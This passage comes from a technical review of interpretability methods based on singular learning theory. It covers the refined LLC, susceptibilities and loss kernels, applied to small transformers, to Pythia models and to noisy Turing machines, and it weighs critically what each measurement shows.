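where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high score means that the later head reads from directions that the earlier one writes to. During LM4, the scores between the multigram heads of the two layers rose together, while those between the layer 0 multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall.

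Wang and colleagues call this pattern of cooperation the multigram circuit. Path patching provides the strongest evidence for it, but only for one receiving head and one kind of pattern. It also removes all the layer 0 multigram heads at once, so it doesn't show which of them 1:5 depends on. The claim that the multigram heads form a circuit across both layers relies more on the composition scores, which show that heads can communicate but not what they pass on. Hoogland told Filan that the team still did not fully understand the model. In Hoogland's account, the refined LLC first suggested that information was moving between layers, and the team then relied heavily on ablations and composition scores to identify the circuit.

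### Cheaper measures and other training runs

Wang and colleagues also asked whether simpler measurements would have given the same results. One was the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which adds up the curvature over all the weights and needs less tuning than the LLC. For the whole model, it showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not the one between LM2 and LM3. For single heads, it partly separated the types in layer 0, but in layer 1 induction head 1:6 looked much like a multigram head. On code, it was too noisy to interpret. They also tried counting the directions with substantial curvature, but the result depended too much on the threshold they chose.

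Tracking the damage from ablation over training picked out the previous-token heads, the current-token head and 1:7. It showed the unusual early behaviour of 0:0 better than the LLC did, but distinguished 1:6 less clearly. Ablation also generally takes less compute, though its results vary somewhat with the replacement value.

At the end of training, the refined LLC ranked the heads in almost the same order as the damage done by replacing each head's output with its output on a different input. The Hessian traces gave a similar order. The sampler's settings may explain part of this agreement, because the LLC estimate is roughly proportional to curvature in any direction where the curvature is well below 6.7. If most of a head's directions have curvature that low, its estimated LLC is close to a rescaled Hessian trace. For ranking the heads of this finished model, the LLC therefore added little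 to measures that take less compute. It was more useful for tracking the heads over training and for comparing ordinary text with code. Tracking them requires checkpoints saved throughout training, which are often unavailable.

Three more training runs, with different random starts, gave broadly similar curves. The whole-model LLC did not always fall during LM3, but the values for multigram heads began to fall after LM2 in every run. Clusters fitted to the first run mostly carried over to the others. In one new run, however, they did not correctly distinguish a previous-token head from a current-token head, and in another they did not separate the current-token head from the rest. Two of the new runs developed only one induction head, so only the third could have a pair that separated on code as 1:6 and 1:7 did.

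### Sixteen parts chosen in advance

All of these measurements depend on dividing the model into heads. The refined LLC can be defined for any subset of the weights, but its definition gives no reason to prefer one subset over another. A mechanism that used half of one head and half of another could affect both values without appearing as a unit. Conversely, a head with several functions gets only one value, as with head 1:3, which completes "neither … nor" and also predicts the full stops in abbreviations.

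Clustering the curves doesn't remove this limitation, because it only groups the heads it is given. It also groups heads that develop alike, whereas the multigram circuit includes heads whose curves moved in opposite directions during LM3. Since the researchers clustered each layer separately, no cluster could have contained the circuit.

Freezing the rest of the network also hides changes that heads could make together without affecting the output, as in the earlier example of two weights that are added. Suppose head 0:7 writes a signal that only head 1:5 reads. Doubling the signal and halving 1:5's sensitivity to it would leave the output unchanged, but making either change while the other head is frozen would alter it. This matters most for heads that work closely together, which a search for circuits needs to find.

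Varying several heads at once would reveal some of this freedom. Wang and colleagues did this with the two induction heads on code, and the joint curve peaked when the full model's main improvement in using earlier text ended. But sixteen heads have 65,535 non-empty subsets, and each needs its own sampling run. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead looked for groups by examining how the same heads respond to changes in the data, but they also took the heads as given.

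## Small language models: how heads respond together to changes in the data

Two attention heads that do similar work should respond similarly when the data change. To find groups of such heads in the same two-layer transformer, Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities. In physics, a susceptibility is how strongly a material responds to a weak outside influence such as a magnetic field.

### From a shift in the data to a covariance

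Let q be the training data and q′ some other text, such as computer code. Replacing a small fraction h of the training data with code gives the mixture

q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′

The loss on this mixture is L + h·ΔL, where ΔL is the loss on code minus the loss on the training data. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights, and ⟨φ⟩ its average over the local posterior. The susceptibility of φ to code is the rate at which this average changes as code comes in, divided by nβ:

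χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

Every new kind of data would seem to need its own round of sampling. In fact, draws from the original posterior are enough:

1. The posterior gives each weight setting a probability proportional to e^(−nβL), apart from the spring. Adding h·ΔL to the loss multiplies this by e^(−nβh·ΔL), which is about 1 − nβh·ΔL when h is small.
2. The probabilities must still sum to 1. Dividing by the new total turns the factor into 1 − nβh·(ΔL − ⟨ΔL⟩), so settings with an above-average ΔL become less likely.
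3. Averaging φ with the new probabilities gives ⟨φ⟩ − nβh·(⟨φ·ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩).
4. The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Differentiating with respect to h and dividing by nβ leaves χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Elliott and Murfet point out that physicists know this result as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. The random fluctuations of an undisturbed system determine how it responds to a small disturbance.

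This invented example uses four equally likely draws of the weights. A deviation is a value minus its column's mean.

| Draw | φ | ΔL | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |

The covariance is 0.0005, so χ is −0.0005. With nβ = 30 and 10% code, the formula predicts that the average of φ will fall by 30 × 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.0015, from 0.02 to 0.0185. Exact reweighting of the four draws gives 0.01854.

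To study a component, Baker and colleagues let φ be the rise in loss on the training data when only that component's weights move. The average of this φ, multiplied by nβ, is the component's refined LLC, so they describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. The exact rate of change would include another term, because an LLC measured on the mixture would also use the mixture's loss.

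### One token at a time

The added data can be as little as one token y after one context x. If ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility of a component C is

χ_xy = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

Averaging a component's per-token susceptibilities over a dataset should give its susceptibility to the whole dataset. Baker and colleagues checked this against whole-dataset measurements that used a 10% mixture, so the per-token averages should have been ten times as large as those measurements. The fitted slope was 9.79, with a correlation of 0.96.

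The per-token values can show why a head responds unusually to a dataset. Head 0:1 responds to code more negatively than most heads do, and much of that response comes from a single token, the space. Its average susceptibility to a space is −1.89, compared with −1.49 for head 0:0. The code sample contained about 43,000 spaces, so they account for about 17,000 of the 60,000 difference between the two heads' total negative responses.

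Baker and colleagues also interpret the sign of each value, after subtracting the head's average over all tokens. They say that a head expresses a token when the value is negative, meaning that changes to the head that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss. They say that it suppresses the token when the value is positive, meaning that changes that make the token more likely tend to raise the overall loss. The same token can have either sign, depending on its context. In posts from the discussion site Hacker News, the values for head 1:7 on the slash character are typically negative in "either/or" phrases and positive in web addresses.

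The terms "expression" and "suppression" suggest more than a covariance can establish. If a head promoted the tokens it expresses, its output should raise their logits. Baker and colleagues compared each head's average susceptibility for a token with its direct effect on that token's logit and found almost no relation. In the heads and datasets they examined, the damage from ablating a head was also nearly uncorrelated, token by token, with its susceptibility. This suggests to them that susceptibilities carry information that ablation misses. But neither test confirms their interpretation of the sign of a susceptibility for individual tokens.

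### The response matrix

A response matrix collects the susceptibilities of many components to many changes in the data. Here each row is a token in its context and each column is a head. Baker and colleagues look for patterns in this matrix to find structure in the network, an approach they call structural inference.

Elliott and Murfet illustrate the idea with a simulated magnet, a 20 by 20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. Empty sites form a wall between regions B and C, which are both open to a larger region, A. They measure the covariance of six spins, two in each region, with the total spin of every region. Each spin has its largest covariance, about 25 to 41, with its own region. Spins in B and C have covariances of about 11 to 16 with A but only 0 to 1 with each other's region, so the wall can be inferred without inspecting the grid.

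The result depends on the temperature. In a similar grid divided into two halves, the covariance of one spin with its own half was sometimes more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. Near the temperature at which distant spins start to line up, the two covariances became almost equal and the wall was no longer detectable. In a neural network, the experimenter sets the corresponding temperature through nβ. Elliott and Murfet also summed the spins over regions they already knew were separate, whereas heads may not be the right regions of a transformer.

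For the transformer, Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen collections of text, including code, legal opinions, emails and scientific papers. They scaled every head's column to the same variance and applied principal component analysis to each layer separately. This method finds the pattern across heads that accounts for the most variation between tokens, then the next such pattern at right angles to it, and so on.

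| Pattern | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Tokens that stand out | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Starts and ends of words | All respond alike |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated sequences, in contrast to word endings | Induction circuit, in contrast to the rest |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, among others | Five heads, including three bracket heads |

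The second pattern separates the heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified by other means. The two induction heads and the previous-token and current-token heads that supply them have one sign, and the other eleven heads have the opposite sign. Under Baker and colleagues' interpretation of the signs, the induction circuit expresses repeated sequences while the other heads suppress them. The susceptibilities of the multigram heads in layer 1 increase with the length of the text, which fits this interpretation because longer texts contain more repetition.

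The analysis finds one group of heads in each layer and matches the groups because the same kinds of tokens stand out in both. It does not test whether the heads pass information to each other. Wang and colleagues needed path patching and composition scores to test that, so calling this result the discovery of a circuit needs some care. The link to brackets is also looser than the link to induction, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. One of the five heads in the third pattern, 1:4, mostly handles phrases made of a verb and a particle.

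### What the uniform 99% means

If every pair of heads in a layer were equally correlated, the first pattern's shares would correspond to correlations of about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. The heads therefore respond almost identically on most tokens.

Baker and colleagues interpret the shared response as word segmentation, the ability to tell where words begin and end. This skill might be distributed across all the heads. But some tokens may be easier to disturb than others, whichever head's weights change. For example, almost any damage might change the prediction of a word's last piece in a characteristic way. To show that segmentation is distributed, one would have to ablate heads alone and in groups.

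Part of the shared response may also come from how Baker and colleagues compute the estimate. They average φ·ΔL over draws in which only one head's weights vary. For the other term, they average ΔL over draws in which all the weights vary, as the formal definition requires. This second average is the same for every head, so it adds a common pattern to all the columns.

The functional differences between heads account for so little of the variance that they could in principle be noise. Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten different selections of tokens and got nearly the same patterns, which rules out an accident in the choice of tokens. The patterns could still come from an error in sampling the weights, because an error in one head's draws would affect its whole column whichever tokens were selected.

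Results from other training runs are more reassuring. Baker and colleagues trained three more models from different random starts, and the second pattern again picked out the induction circuit in each. The induction heads are in different places in these models (1:0 in one, 1:6 in another, and 1:1 and 1:3 in the last), so a chance fluctuation would be unlikely to match them every time. An analysis of whole-dataset susceptibilities during training also separated the induction heads from the multigram heads in layer 1, though the uniform pattern accounted for a smaller share in that analysis, 85.78%.

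A pattern that accounts for little of the variance can still matter to the model, because the analysis measures how much responses vary across the sampled tokens, not how much the model's performance depends on that variation. But since the patterns that distinguish one head from another account for so little of the variance, researchers who keep only the largest pattern, as people often do to remove noise, would throw them all away.

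### A map of development

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applies the same measurements to a small transformer throughout training. It treats each token as a point whose coordinates are the heads' susceptibilities, and plots the points with UMAP, a method designed to reduce many dimensions to a few while keeping neighbouring points close together.

The resulting shape has a long axis that runs from tokens the heads generally express to tokens they generally suppress. Layers corresponding to the induction circuit appear across this axis during training. Another group of points, which the study calls the "spacing fin", consists of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens. The study interprets this group as a sign of a previously unknown structure for counting spacing tokens. Models trained from different random starts develop similar shapes.

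The spacing fin is a more interesting result than the induction circuit because the researchers did not know to look for it. But the fin is a group of tokens in a picture, not a group of weights, so it only suggests that the network treats runs of spaces specially. Showing that particular heads count the spaces would take an intervention, such as removing the count and checking whether the model indents the next line of code by the wrong amount.

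### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved from pictures to an automatic search for groups of tokens. They studied Pythia-14M, which has MLPs as well as attention heads. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and measured the susceptibilities of 32 components to each token.

The uniform pattern is weaker in this model, at 71% of the variance, but it would still dominate any comparison between tokens. Gordon and colleagues removed most of it by subtracting each token's average over the 32 components. They then linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours stronger links, and searched for groups with low conductance:

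conductance of a group = strength of the links that leave it / total strength of its members' links

If the members' links have a total strength of 100 and those leading outside have a strength of 10, the conductance is 0.1. The search for such groups works as follows:

1. Pick a token at random and follow links from it at random, occasionally jumping back to the start.
2. Rank the tokens by how often this walk visits them.
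3. Go down the ranking and stop where the tokens so far have the lowest conductance.
4. Discard the result if it has fewer than 20 tokens or includes nearly everything the walk reached. Otherwise, record it as a cluster.
5. Set aside the tokens already covered and start again, until fewer than 0.1% remain.

The search found 510 clusters, averaging 976 tokens each. They cover at most about 498,000 of the 780,000 tokens, so more than a third belong to no cluster.

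Many clusters separate different uses of the same character. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks that mark italics fall in different clusters, as do opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters group different tokens with the same use, such as the letters h, u, y, o and w as variables after a multiplication sign, or "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. Some clusters form sequences, such as the separate clusters in web pages for the bracket that opens a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag.

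Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters through modes, which are patterns in the text itself. For example, three equally common contexts might all end in a full stop. The first is always followed by a capitalised word, the second always by a new line, and the third by each half the time. A standard matrix decomposition of these probabilities gives one mode for the average of the two continuations and another for the contrast between them. The third context has no weight in the contrast mode.

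The susceptibilities of a token are then a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄

The weights s_αβ(xy) depend only on the text, the responses χ_αβ also depend on the model, and χ̄ is a constant. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their weights are similar, and so are their susceptibilities. A cluster should form where many tokens share a mode that the model responds to strongly.

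The formula only rewrites the susceptibilities in new coordinates, so it holds even for an untrained network. The connection between clusters and modes remains a hypothesis. Computing the modes would require the true probabilities of all possible texts, which nobody knows, so Gordon and colleagues cannot check that each cluster matches a mode.

### Who judged the clusters, and against what

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the descriptions of the clusters, and people reviewed them. For a closer check, Gordon and colleagues took 30 examples from each of twelve clusters and recorded how many fitted the cluster's theme. More than 90% of the examples fitted in seven clusters, and fewer than 75% fitted in only one. However, they chose only some of the twelve clusters at random, and picked others because they illustrated meaning or grammar well or contained an unusual variety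 of tokens. All the randomly chosen clusters scored above 90%.

These figures need a comparison with groups made in a simpler way. Sorting text by the current token and the one before it would also produce groups with obvious themes, such as "States" after "United", and many of the 510 clusters are of this kind. On average, the tokens in a cluster are about as varied as a set of two to four equally common tokens. Several clusters also have nearly the same description, including two that consist of "States" after "United" and four that consist mainly of "and" in lists or scientific text. The number 510 therefore depends partly on where the search divided the tokens.

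Gordon and colleagues tested whether the shape of the loss matters by setting nβ to zero, which removes the loss from the sampling distribution and leaves equal random noise in every direction. The same procedure found 288 clusters instead of 510. These clusters were smaller and less varied, and they no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The local posterior therefore provides information that plain noise does not, although plain noise still produced more than half as many clusters. This baseline still measures how losses vary together, so it does not show how much a method based on the text alone would find.

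### The half that matches sparse autoencoders

Gordon and colleagues also looked for evidence from another method, sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. These directions are called features. They often have a recognisable meaning, and many researchers use them as an alternative to neurons. Agreement between features and susceptibilities would be informative because features describe activations, whereas susceptibilities depend on movements of the weights.

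No suitable autoencoders existed for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used ones that other researchers had trained on the larger Pythia-70M. They sampled up to 30 tokens from each cluster and looked at the 60 tokens of text around each one. They counted a feature as active if its value at the sampled token was in roughly the top tenth of its values in that stretch. A cluster had a match if one of its strongest features was active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match.

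The matched features were selective, usually active on less than 5% of the tokens in other clusters. The search covered three layers with 32,768 features each, and Gordon and colleagues do not report how many matches it would find for groups formed without susceptibilities, so it is unclear how often a match would occur by chance. A match also does not guarantee that the feature and the cluster have the same meaning. One feature matches at least five clusters with different descriptions, including "Let" at the start of a maths problem, the variable v after "Let", and a command for loading packages in a typesetting language.

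The unmatched half of the clusters could include structure that autoencoders miss, but there are more ordinary explanations. Some broad clusters, such as those for prepositions and auxiliary verbs, have no match. If the autoencoder has one feature for "to" and another for "by", neither will be active on 80% of a cluster that contains both. The two methods were also applied to different models. Gordon and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the match rate, because an autoencoder can describe one token with several features while their search places it in only one cluster.

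Next, they tested whether the clusters persist in larger models. They measured the susceptibilities of the same tokens in five Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights, and recalculated the conductance of the original clusters. It remained well below 1, whereas random sets of tokens have a conductance of about 1. Random sets are a weak baseline, because the members of a cluster often share a token or come from the same kind of document. Sets matched for those properties would better show whether the larger models have the same internal structure or merely respond to the same regularities in the text.

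A new search found only 241 to 358 clusters in each of the larger models. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder with more weights, that distances become noisier with more components, and that clusters are less distinct in a model that responds to more patterns at once. Baker and colleagues estimate that measuring every attention head costs about $2,000 for one checkpoint of Pythia-410M and $5,000 for one of Pythia-1.4B. The measurements could also help guide training, because inverting the response matrix would indicate which changes to the training data produce a desired change in the model.

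### Comparing inputs without choosing components

All these response matrices have columns for components that the researchers chose. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, avoid that choice by letting all the weights vary and comparing the losses on two inputs, z and z′:

K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ_z(w), ℓ_z′(w))

A large positive value of K means that the same changes to the weights tend to improve the model's answers to both inputs or worsen both. Dividing K by the two standard deviations gives a correlation between −1 and 1.

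Susceptibilities are closely related to the Bayesian influence function, which Adam and colleagues credit to Kreer and colleagues (2025). If φ is the loss on z′ and the change in the data is a little extra weight on z, the susceptibility formula gives minus the covariance of the losses on z and z′. A positive covariance predicts that more training on z would reduce the expected loss on z′. Researchers use influence functions to trace a model's behaviour back to training examples. The classical version multiplies by the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist when the loss has flat directions. The Bayesian version avoids this inverse because it needs only draws from the posterior.

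Adam and colleagues prove that the covariance is zero if two tasks depend on separate sets of weights and the loss is the sum of a term for each task. They tested this on a two-layer transformer trained to do both addition and division modulo 97, with different input tokens for the two operations. Across 10,000 problems, the covariances between addition and division clustered tightly around zero, while those within each operation were much larger. A map based on the correlations showed one group for each operation and a small third group for problems that divide zero, whose answer is always zero.

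The result matches the theory's prediction for separate mechanisms, but Adam and colleagues did not know from other evidence whether the transformer had them. Using different tokens for the two operations already ensures that some of the weights are separate.

Adam and colleagues also applied the method to Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on photographs in 1,000 categories. Strongly correlated images often shared a colour, texture, shape or subject. On a map of 10,000 images, animals separated from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. The animals divided further into groups such as dogs, birds and insects. These groupings broadly match WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning. To keep the map from merely reproducing the labels, they removed links between images of the same category before drawing it. The map had no such order before training, and broad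 divisions appeared before fine ones as training progressed.

The method still depends on the sampler's settings, especially the strength of the spring, and Adam and colleagues stress that it finds correlations rather than causes. It also doesn't locate anything in the network. A high correlation between two dog photographs suggests that the network processes them with some of the same weights, but doesn't show which ones.

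## Turing machines whose structure is known exactly

Researchers cannot check the clusters they find in Pythia-14M against a known structure, because nobody knows exactly how the model processes a quotation mark, for example. A short table of rules specifies a Turing machine's structure exactly. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) measures susceptibilities on such machines, where one can prove or refute a claim that the loss reveals their structure.

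### A table of rules as a point in space

A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one square at a time, and a few internal states. For each combination of symbol and state, its transition table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. These tables are discrete, so they can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, and they have no loss surface to study.

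*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) made the space of Turing machines continuous by replacing each fixed table entry with a probability distribution. For example, "on reading A in state q₀, go to s₁" might become "go to s₁ with probability 0.9 and to s₂ with probability 0.1". A table of such distributions is a noisy Turing machine. Ordinary machines are the corners of this space, where every probability is 0 or 1. A component is one table entry, and its weights are the probabilities in that entry.

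The loss measures how often noise spoils the answer. If h_x(w) is the probability that the noisy machine w ends in the wrong state on input x after a fixed number of steps, and q(x) is the probability of that input, then

H(w) = Σ q(x) · h_x(w)²

A machine that always gives the right answer has a loss of zero. The susceptibility of an entry to an input is again the negative of the covariance between the loss when only that entry varies and the loss on that input.

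### Two machines for one language

In the main task, a machine should accept a string of As and Bs or of 0s and 1s if it contains an A or a 0, and reject it otherwise. Snikkers and colleagues use the 28 strings of one to three symbols, 22 of which a machine should accept. Each string's probability comes from choosing the alphabet, then the length, then the string, each uniformly at random.

The machines are finite automata, which read from left to right and never write, so a table entry gives only the next state. Each has a start state q₀, two final states (accept and reject), and two intermediate states, s₁ and s₂. It runs for five steps and reads blanks after the string ends.

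One machine, M1, stays in q₀ while it reads Bs or 1s. The first A or 0 sends it to s₁, where it stays until the string ends and then accepts. If the string ends before any A or 0 appears, M1 goes to s₂ and rejects. Another machine, M4, accepts as soon as it reads an A or a 0. The first B or 1 sends it to one of the states s₁ and s₂, a second sends it to the other, and it rejects if the string ends while it is in either. Both machines accept BBA and reject BB, but M1 uses s₁ only for strings it accepts and s₂ only for strings it rejects, whereas M4 uses both states for both kinds of string.

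This difference affects how the loss changes near each machine. Suppose M1's entry for reading A in q₀ leads to s₂ instead of s₁ with probability 0.1. The machine then has a 0.1 chance of wrongly rejecting any string of letters that contains an A, and its other answers don't change. Those strings have a total probability of 17/48, so the loss is 17/48 × 0.01, or about 0.0035. At M4, the loss is flat in the direction that confuses the two intermediate states, because both lead to acceptance on an A or 0 and to rejection on a blank.

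### Why separate paths give a matrix of low rank

Snikkers and colleagues call a machine path-separable if its states other than q₀ can be divided into an accept side and a reject side so that accepting runs never enter the reject side and rejecting runs never enter the accept side. M1 is path-separable, with s₁ on the accept side and s₂ on the reject side, but M4 is not.

The susceptibilities form a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each table entry. One block of this matrix pairs accepted inputs with the entries for states on the reject side, and another pairs rejected inputs with the entries for states on the accept side. By the first theorem, each block has rank at most 2 for any path-separable machine that solves the task. Every column in a block can therefore be built by scaling and adding the same two lists of numbers.

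The proof starts from the fact that an accepted input never uses the entries for s₂ in M1. If only one of those entries varies, the loss on that input stays at zero, and most of the covariance disappears. What remains has the form

χ = a_C · b_x + c_C

where b_x is the average loss on input x when all entries vary, and a_C and c_C depend only on the entry C. Every column of the block is therefore a multiple of the list of b_x values plus a constant, which makes two lists in all. The theorem assumes that noise in one entry cannot affect a step that uses another entry.

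The b_x term arises because the definition averages one factor over draws in which every weight varies. In Baker and colleagues' language model, the same averaging added a common pattern to the heads' columns. If both averages used draws in which only the single entry varies, each column in the block would be constant, so the block's rank would be at most 1.

M1's estimated ranks are 1 for accepted inputs and 2 for rejected ones. With the same division of states, M4 has ranks of 4 and 5. The theorem doesn't predict those higher values, since it covers only path-separable machines.

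### What renaming the symbols does

M1 and M4 treat letters and digits alike. If you exchange A with 0 and B with 1 throughout either machine's table, the table stays the same. A third machine, M3, uses one intermediate state for letters and the other for digits, so its table stays the same only if you also swap those two states, s₁ and s₂. Snikkers and colleagues call these exchanges recoding symmetries.

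By the second theorem, if a machine has a recoding symmetry, applying the exchange to the rows and columns of its susceptibility matrix leaves the matrix unchanged. In M1, for example, the entry for reading A in q₀ responds to the input BA exactly as the entry for reading 0 in q₀ responds to the input 10. The exchange only changes names, so it turns every noisy version of M1 into another noisy version with the same loss, and the covariances must therefore match.

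The argument works only if the input probabilities, the prior distribution over noisy machines and the simulator don't depend on the names either. The simulator is a universal Turing machine, which runs other machines from their tables. Murfet and Troiani's simulator fails this condition because, under noise, its behaviour depends on the order of the table's entries. Snikkers and colleagues designed a simulator that doesn't depend on the order.

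The symmetry test splits each estimated matrix into a part that the exchange preserves and a part whose sign it reverses. The symmetry defect is the second part's share of the matrix's total squared size. M1 has a defect of 0.040 for the exchange it respects and 0.297 for the version that also swaps s₁ and s₂. For M4, the two figures are 0.011 and 0.217.

Any measurement that doesn't depend on names would pass this test, including the damage from ablating table entries one at a time. The theorem is a minimum requirement for a method of detecting structure, and is no reason to prefer susceptibilities over ablation.

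### Testing every automaton

A table with five symbols and three non-final states has 15 free entries. Each entry can take five values, so there are about 30.5 billion possible tables. Of these, 18,980,499 give the correct answer on all 28 strings. Many differ only in entries that no run uses, so Snikkers and colleagues set each unused entry to keep the current state, which left 38,019 distinct machines. They estimated a susceptibility matrix for each.

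Each path-separable machine had a division of its states for which both blocks had rank at most 2, as the theorem requires. No machine that mixes its paths had such a division, so the converse also held for these machines. Snikkers and colleagues have not proved the converse, which an interpreter needs to infer the structure from the measurement.

For path-separable machines, the loss on an unaffected input is zero in every draw, so the estimates satisfy the bound for any number of draws. Their agreement with the theorem is therefore better evidence that the code is correct than that the sampling is accurate.

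For the converse, the third singular values are evidence that the high ranks did not come from sampling noise, which could in principle have raised them. The third singular value measures the strength of the third independent pattern in a block. In blocks that exceeded the bound, its median was 52% of the largest singular value, and in 99% of them it was above 10%. In the blocks that the theorem covers, it was below a ten-millionth of the largest.

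A single block was not always enough to tell whether a machine's paths were separate. With s₁ on the accept side and s₂ on the reject side, the block for rejected inputs had rank 2 in most machines, whether or not their paths were separate. The block for accepted inputs was much more informative, and its rank exceeded the bound in 99.8% of the machines that violated this division.

The experiment tests less variety than 38,019 machines might suggest. Since B is a rejected string and BA an accepted one, a machine is in the same state after the first symbol of either. A path-separable machine must therefore still be in q₀ after reading a B, and likewise after a 1. Snikkers and colleagues searched by trial and error for table entries that explain the clusters of matrices, and found that the main division follows this rule. For this language, then, the structure that the ranks detect depends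 mostly on two of the 15 entries.

Even so, a linear classifier trained on the matrices correctly labelled every machine as path-separable or not when that machine was held out of training. More than a third of the classifier's squared weight was on the block that pairs rejected inputs with the entries for s₁ and s₂, although that block makes up only 14% of the matrix. The first principal component of the matrices, the pattern that varies most between machines, had a correlation of 0.84 with the average time a machine took to reach a final state.

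Most of these experiments used the older simulator, which doesn't meet the conditions of the symmetry theorem, but the symmetries still appeared approximately. When Snikkers and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own simulator, machines that respect the exchange of letters and digits had a median defect of 0.015, compared with 0.183 for the rest.

The results also depend on the sampler's settings. At low inverse temperature β, the path-separable cluster overlaps with machines that mix their paths only slightly, and the two groups separate gradually as β rises to about 17. The main experiments used β = 30 and a prior that keeps each entry close to its correct value. With a looser prior, a slower sampler gave almost the same matrix for one test automaton, with a similarity of at least 0.988 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the prior used in the experiments, the similarity was only 0.49,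 and the slower sampler needed thousands of small steps for each draw. The individual susceptibilities therefore lack an independent check at the main experiments' settings, although the contrast in ranks is too large to depend on their exact values.

### Errors that the second derivatives miss

Murfet and Troiani had already worked out what the second derivatives of the loss mean for a noisy machine. Let w_i be the probability of error i, which replaces one value in the table with a particular wrong one. The universal machine may use an entry several times in a run, so let g_i(x) be the number of places where a single error of this kind would spoil the answer on input x. Then, at a machine that solves the task,

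∂²H / ∂w_i ∂w_j = 2 · E[ g_i(x) · g_j(x) ]

where E is the average over inputs. If no input is vulnerable to both errors, the second derivative is zero. A machine that handles two kinds of input with separate parts of its table therefore has a block of zeros in its Hessian. This is an earlier counterpart of the theorem on separate paths.

They calculated the whole Hessian for a machine that looks for an A in strings of one or two letters and runs for two steps. The table allows 30 kinds of error, but the loss curves in only four independent directions. Twenty-four of the errors cannot cause a wrong answer on their own, so each gives a flat direction. The other two flat directions combine errors that can. For example, failing to accept on an A and failing to move right past a B both cause a wrong answer only on the input BA, so an increase in the probability of one could offset a decrease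 in the other. This is impossible in a real noisy machine, because both probabilities are already zero and one would have to become negative.

The loss can still change at higher order along a direction where the Hessian is flat, as with the loss w⁴ in earlier examples. Murfet and Troiani relate this to error correction. If there are d allowed kinds of error and the machine gives the right answer even when any C of them occur together, its learning coefficient is at most d/(2(C + 1)), compared with d/2 for a regular model. They have to restrict the allowed errors because no later step can repair a mistake in the final state.

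Snikkers and colleagues give a minimal example of what the Hessian misses. A machine starts in the reject state and should accept every string of one or more As. Reading an A should move it to the accept state permanently, but with probability w it stays in the reject state. Reading a blank always moves it to the accept state. Suppose the machine runs for three steps and the inputs A, AA and AAA are equally likely.

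On A and AA, the machine reads a blank before it stops, which repairs any error. On AAA, it gives the wrong answer only if it fails three times in a row, which has probability w³. The loss is therefore w⁶/3. Its second derivative at w = 0 is zero, so the Hessian does not show that this entry affects the loss. The learning coefficient is 1/6, which equals Murfet and Troiani's bound for one kind of error with C = 2.

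For large β, the susceptibilities are close to

χ(A) = χ(AA) = 1/(6β²) and χ(AAA) = −1/(3β²)

The sign of the susceptibility distinguishes AAA, the only input that exposes the fault, from A and AA. Giving AAA more weight increases the penalty for errors, so the posterior moves towards smaller w and the expected loss falls. Giving A or AA more weight leaves less for AAA, and the expected loss rises.

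Snikkers and colleagues then let the machine also write wrong symbols. These errors have no effect because the head always moves right and never returns to a square it has written on. The Hessian is zero for both the writing errors and the failure to move to the accept state, but the susceptibilities are zero on every input only for the writing errors.

This is an advantage over curvature at a single point, but the refined LLC and ablation also separate the two cases. The refined LLC is 1/6 for the failure to accept and 0 for the writing errors. In the ablation, setting w to 1 makes the machine reject AAA and accept the other two inputs. How much susceptibilities or the LLC add to curvature in a language model has to be tested by experiment, as in the study of Pythia-1B in the next section.

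### Table entries and neurons

The theorems rely on a division into parts that a neural network doesn't provide. Each entry in the machine's transition table has a fixed role, and each probability in it belongs to a named outcome, whereas the neurons of a linear network are only one of many possible choices of coordinates. If the columns of the susceptibility matrix mixed entries for s₁ with entries for s₂, the low-rank blocks could disappear without any change to the machine.

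Even the right components still have to be grouped correctly. Two intermediate states can be divided into an accept side and a reject side in only four ways, so Snikkers and colleagues could check them all. With 20 intermediate states, there would be about a million ways.

The proof about separate paths also requires a component that can vary alone without changing the output for some inputs. An automaton meets this condition whenever a run never enters a particular state. In a standard transformer, every attention head processes every input, and a small change to a head's weights will usually change every prediction a little. These machines also reach zero loss, which a language model never does. An approximate version of the theorem, with blocks that are close to low rank, might hold under such conditions, but Snikkers and colleagues don't prove one. The 38,019 machines also came from a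 complete list of tables, not from training.

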